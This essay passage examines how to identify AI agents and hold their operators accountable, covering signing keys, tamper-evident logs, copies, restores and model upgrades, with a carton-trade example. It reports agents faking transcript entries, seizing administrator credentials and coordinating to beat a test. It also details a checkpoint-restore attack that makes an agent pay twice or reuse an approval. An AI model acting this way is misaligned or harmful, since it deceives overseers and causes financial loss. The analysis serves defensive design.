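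Making operators accountable also gives them a reason to supervise their agents, including those that outsiders can't tell apart. This is less of a burden on honest operators than proving that every agent is unique, because they already answer for their staff. The obvious way for an operator to avoid liability is to use a shell company with no assets. The food company could prevent this by requiring each operator, rather than each agent, to provide insurance or a deposit large enough to cover the order.

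This works better for payments than for opinions. A false reference does its damage before anyone can sue, and the food company may never learn that the references came from one firm. When the outcome depends on a count, as with votes and ratings, someone still has to work out how many separate operators are behind it.

Even if we counted operators perfectly, we wouldn't know whether they judge independently. Three carton makers with different owners can agree on a price, and ten honest customers can have the same blind spot because they all use the same model. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm instead used a model chosen at random from those in the study, about 20% got none.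 The firms were separate and hadn't colluded, but their models often rejected the same applicants.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misaligned behaviour arising from an agent's context may also be correlated across instances. A hidden instruction that fools one company's purchasing agent could fool its competitors' agents at around the same time, and each operator would be accountable for its own loss.

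*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that greater reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding (tying answers to outside evidence), not from consensus. The purchasing agent could follow that advice by ordering five sample cartons and having somebody in the warehouse load them with jars to see whether they collapse, which matters more than how many customers recommended them.

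## Copies, successors and keys the operator holds

Suppose the supplier gives each of its forty sales agents its own key. The food company receives an offer of 200 cartons for 410 euros, a tenth of the usual price, signed with agent 17's key, and accepts at once. The supplier refuses to deliver and blames a malfunction in agent 17. The signature is valid, but it doesn't show what happened inside the supplier's system, where the supplier controls the machines, the prompts and usually the keys.

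### What a signature shows about the agent

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* treats a signature made with an agent's private key as incorruptible proof of the agent's action. This is fair if the only possible forgers are outsiders without the key, but the supplier's administrator can also get an offer signed. If the key is in a file, he can copy it and sign the offer on his own laptop. If a separate program guards the key, he may be able to send that program a text to sign. He can also edit the agent's prompt so that the agent makes the offer itself. In each case, the food company can tell from the valid signature that the supplier's system signed the offer, but not whether the agent chose to make it.

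This hardly matters for deciding which company is responsible for the offer, since the supplier controls all of these routes. *How to Count AIs* applies the same principle to a proposed legal form, the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. Any act that carries the company's digital certificate would count as the company's own, even if the agent responsible had exceeded its authority.

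Who used the key matters more when deciding whether to blame the agent. An employee could give a friend a discount in agent 17's name, or the supplier could pass off a deliberate fraud as misbehaviour by its AI. Asking agent 17 wouldn't help much, because the people who control its key also control its memory. If it denies making the offer, it may be right, or somebody may have deleted its record of the offer.

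*How to Count AIs* illustrates the danger with twins. Anna is blamed for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, so punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. The paper proposes that the law give AI agents incentives of their own, which requires "thick" identity, the ability to tell one agent from another. "Thin" identity only links an act to a human owner. A key that the operator can use at will provides thin identity at most. If an employee signs an offer with agent 17's key and the supplier retrains agent 17 in response, the employee can sign another with agent 18's key tomorrow.

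### Hardware, outside logs and second signatures

In *AgentKernel* (2026), a local program called the kernel signs on the agent's behalf. The operator can store the key in a file, in the operating system's keychain or in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor. An administrator can copy a key from a file. If the hardware works as intended, he can't copy it from the protected area, but while he controls the machine he may still be able to use it by sending requests to the kernel.

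*InterSAGE* (2026) argues that an agent with such a kernel can deny a signed act only by claiming that somebody compromised the kernel. Others could then judge the claim by how well the kernel protected the key. But the agent could also claim that the kernel worked perfectly and signed a text that came from the administrator, or from a prompt he had changed. To rule out text from the administrator, the hardware would have to sign only for a program it had measured, and the measurement would have to cover the prompt too to rule out a changed one. Even then, the operator could choose which emails the agent reads.

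A supplier can't as easily alter its log unnoticed if an outside auditor holds hashes of it. The supplier's software could hash each log entry together with the previous entry's hash, and send the latest hash to the auditor every hour. If the supplier later altered entry 50, the hashes of that entry and every later one would change and no longer match the auditor's copies.

The auditor still wouldn't know whether entry 50 was true when the software wrote it. In the July 2026 incident, some of OpenAI's agents learned to make their transcripts show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found such faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though all those they noticed were small, obvious tests. They also had to rely on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. The program that writes a log therefore has to be out of the agent's reach, and out of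 the operator's too if outsiders don't trust the operator.

A second signature from someone else can limit what the operator does alone. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires a payment processor to check the user's own signature on the payment instruction. If the food company's purchasing manager keeps her key on her phone, an administrator who controls the purchasing agent would have to deceive her or get hold of the phone to send 4,100 euros. Her signature shows who approved the payment, but not which agent proposed it or why.

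### What separate keys do inside one company

The supplier normally has no reason to forge its own agents' signatures, so separate keys give it better evidence than they give an outsider. Suppose each of its forty agents sends 500 messages a day. If they all share a key, the supplier may have to search 20,000 messages to trace the 410-euro offer. With separate keys, it can start with agent 17's 500. It can also cancel agent 17's key and keep the other thirty-nine agents running.

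Separate credentials also allow narrow permissions. In an example from *How to Count AIs*, Claude holds an A-corp's master key and gives each of seventeen instances a more limited token. One instance may inspect network settings but not change them. Another may look into paid services but not buy any, and a third may spend up to $100. A bank that receives the third token only has to check its signature and limit, not decide whether the seventeen instances are one agent or many. It still shouldn't count their approvals as seventeen independent opinions.

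These benefits depend on the system that issues the keys. Whoever controls it can issue a second key for agent 17 or invent an agent 41, and the supplier's investigation will then lead to the wrong machine, so the issuing system should be somewhere the sales agents can't reach. The concern is practical, because in July OpenAI's agents obtained administrator credentials for the internal server that carried their message board.

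### An instance copied with its key

When the agent behind a key changes, even an honest operator with a secure issuing system has to decide who may use the key, who is responsible for earlier promises and what to tell verifiers.

Suppose agent 17 promises the food company on Monday that the company can buy 200 cartons for 4,100 euros until Friday. On Tuesday the supplier copies the agent, with its memory and key, to a second server. On Wednesday one copy sells the supplier's last 200 cartons to the food company, and the other sells the same cartons to a bakery. Both signatures are valid, and both copies have a record of Monday's promise.

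Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, point out that an identifier can't show which copy should act for the agent, because both copies have it. When they move an agent to another machine, they use fencing. The operator gives the active copy a number, say 7. Before the move, the operator stops that copy and raises the number to 8, and every system that follows the rule then rejects instructions marked 7. If the supplier wants both copies to run, it has to coordinate them or let only one sell.

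Fencing works only among systems that check the number. A stolen copy with valid credentials could still use an outside bank or chat service. Zhao and Zhao note that to stop it, the service would have to block the copy or somebody would have to cancel the credentials.

The simplest solution is for the original to keep the key and the copy to get a new one before it takes any orders. The supplier remains responsible for Monday's promise whichever copy the food company reaches, and it is also accountable to the bakery. It should tell the purchasing agent that there are now two copies and which one can accept the order.

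### An instance restored to an earlier state

Many agent programs let an operator return an agent to an earlier checkpoint after a crash or a mistake. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how a dishonest payee could exploit this:

1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number and sends the money.
2. The agent contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a faulty reply that crashes the agent.
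3. The software restores the agent to a point before the payment.
4. The agent sends the money again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. Bob now has $1,000.

Banks use reference numbers to catch duplicate payments, but this works only if the sender repeats the same number. An ordinary program can be written to do this, but a language model tends to write a slightly different request each time. The team tested the attack on Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. With only 10 restored runs, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 100%.

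The second attack reuses a permission. An employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, has the agent delete it, and then restores the agent to its state just after the approval. The agent has the approval again and no record of using it, so the employee tells it to delete another customer's data. The attack worked both times when the server checked only the signature on the approval. When the server kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt to reuse one.

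Zheng and colleagues propose a program outside the agent that records irreversible actions and uses a small language model to compare new requests with old ones. They haven't built it yet, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes or be tricked. They also reviewed problems reported in 12 agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed an action would happen exactly once.

In the carton trade, the supplier might restore agent 17 on Tuesday to its state from before Monday's promise. The agent would then deny the promise in good faith, although its signature is on it. A fresh nonce wouldn't reveal the problem, because the restored agent still has its key and can answer correctly. If a verifier uses a counter for its challenges, restoring it also returns the counter to an earlier value, and answers that a thief recorded before the restore become valid again.

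The restored agent can keep the key if no other copy is running, but the supplier should first compare the agent's memory with an outside record of what it has signed. The supplier still has to honour the promise, since it could otherwise cancel any bad deal by restoring the agent to an earlier state. It should also tell the purchasing agent which period is missing from agent 17's memory, so that the purchasing agent can send back the signed offer.

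### A model upgraded under the same key

Suppose the supplier instead replaces agent 17's model but keeps the agent's key, name, prompt and memory. Zhao and Zhao would regard it as the same agent, because they define a lasting agent by its identity record, memory and software, and treat the model as replaceable.

Researchers moved an established agent from OpenAI's Codex to Claude, and its identity, memory and task records survived. In a supervised test, they also moved an agent from Codex to a system called Muse and back five times, and it completed its task on the first attempt each time. They stress that these results don't show that an agent behaves the same after a move. A new session may even get the agent's name wrong, answering "who are you?" with the name of its software or chat account.

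The purchasing agent may care whether the model behind agent 17 has changed. If agent 17 has sent 50 correct invoices, the old model produced them, and the new one might read account numbers less accurately. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether agents act according to a declared identity when the model changes. The paper separates this question from cryptographic identity and from proof that two runs belong to the same party. Agent 17 could behave differently under a new model while keeping its old key, and a stranger's agent could imitate its behavior without having the key.

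*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) suggests detecting a change in an agent's model by giving the agent a standard set of inputs and hashing its average behaviour. An ordinary hash couldn't show whether the new model was slightly or dangerously different, and the hash might change even when the model stayed the same.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) takes the opposite approach and ties the key to the model. An agent's weights are computed from its private key, and a program on the Solana blockchain checks the match each time the agent's state changes. If an operator swaps the model, the blockchain rejects the swap, although the operator scripted all four rejections tested on the blockchain. The operator can still stop or seize the agent. An upgrade would presumably require a new key, so the supplier would have to transfer agent 17's open promises to the new identity.

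When a supplier changes the model behind a sales agent, it seems reasonable to keep the key if the credential doesn't name a model, and to issue a new credential if it does. The supplier is still bound by the promise. It should tell the purchasing agent when it changed the model, and the purchasing agent could then check the next ten account numbers by other means before relying on agent 17's record again.

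### A successor that receives notes

A handover took place on OpenAI's improvised message board. By the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the board, had concluded that its task was impossible because the bug it was supposed to exploit couldn't reveal the secret it had to find. That morning it heard from PHASEONE[big], the second agent with the same task, which had picked its name to tell the two apart.

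The newcomer, PHASEONE[big], asked for PHASEONE10841's full notes, said it had a much larger budget left, and promised to give credit. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research and posted an encoded file of its findings and projects. PHASEONE[big] called PHASEONE10841 "my predecessor" and relied on its work. It decided not to check one component's source code again because PHASEONE10841 had confirmed that the code had already been inspected.

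PHASEONE10841 also mistakenly told its successor, PHASEONE[big], that the test's scorer would reject a secret obtained in the wrong way. Other agents believed this after reading the published description of the test, so PHASEONE[big] might have reached the same conclusion by itself. OpenAI ran no such check, so most of the work that PHASEONE[big] assigned to other agents was aimed at getting past something that didn't exist. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* describes inherited notes as a way for each generation of agents to start where the last one stopped, but a successor that doesn't check the notes also inherits their errors.

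Neither agent had a signing key at that point. If PHASEONE10841 had owned one and included it in the file, its successor and anyone else who read the board could have signed messages in its name. Choosing a new name was sensible because it let readers tell the two agents' messages apart, as long as nobody lied about their name.

The supplier could follow the same practice when agent 17's run ends and agent 41 receives its notes. Agent 41 should get its own key, and the supplier should sign a statement that agent 41 is taking over the offer of 4,100 euros. The notes alone don't make agent 41 responsible for anything, but the supplier is still bound by what agent 17 promised. The purchasing agent should receive the statement, along with a warning if agent 41 hasn't checked the notes.

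### Four rules for deciding who is who

None of the obvious rules for deciding whether two messages come from the same agent works in all four cases, though each is useful for something.

| Identity belongs to | Useful for | Case that defeats the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The key | Permissions and revocation | Copy: two instances sell the same cartons, but the rule counts them as one agent |
| The run | Tracing an action to one process | Restored instance: it counts as a new agent, so nobody made Monday's promise |
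| The program | Predicting behaviour | Upgrade: a new model ends the old agent and its promises overnight |
| The operator | Liability | Successor: OpenAI ran both PHASEONE agents, so the rule can't say which one passed on the mistake |

Under the first rule, keeping the key in hardware that nobody can copy would prevent two instances on different machines from holding the same key, but the agent would lose its identity if the hardware failed. It also wouldn't help with an upgrade, since a different model could use the same hardware. The operator rule works best for payments and promises, because the supplier has to answer for all forty agents anyway, but it is too coarse for finding a fault or withdrawing one agent's permission.

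The purchasing agent can use a different rule for each decision. Before it pays, it needs to know who the operator is. Before it accepts a price, it needs to know that the key carries permission to sell. If it wants to rely on an earlier conversation or a good record, it also needs to know which run and program it is dealing with. *AgentKernel*'s identity card ties a key to the developer, code, operator and deployment. An honest supplier could add the time it last started or restored the agent. If that time is later than Monday's promise, the purchasing agent can ask agent 17 to confirm the price before sending the 4,100 euros.
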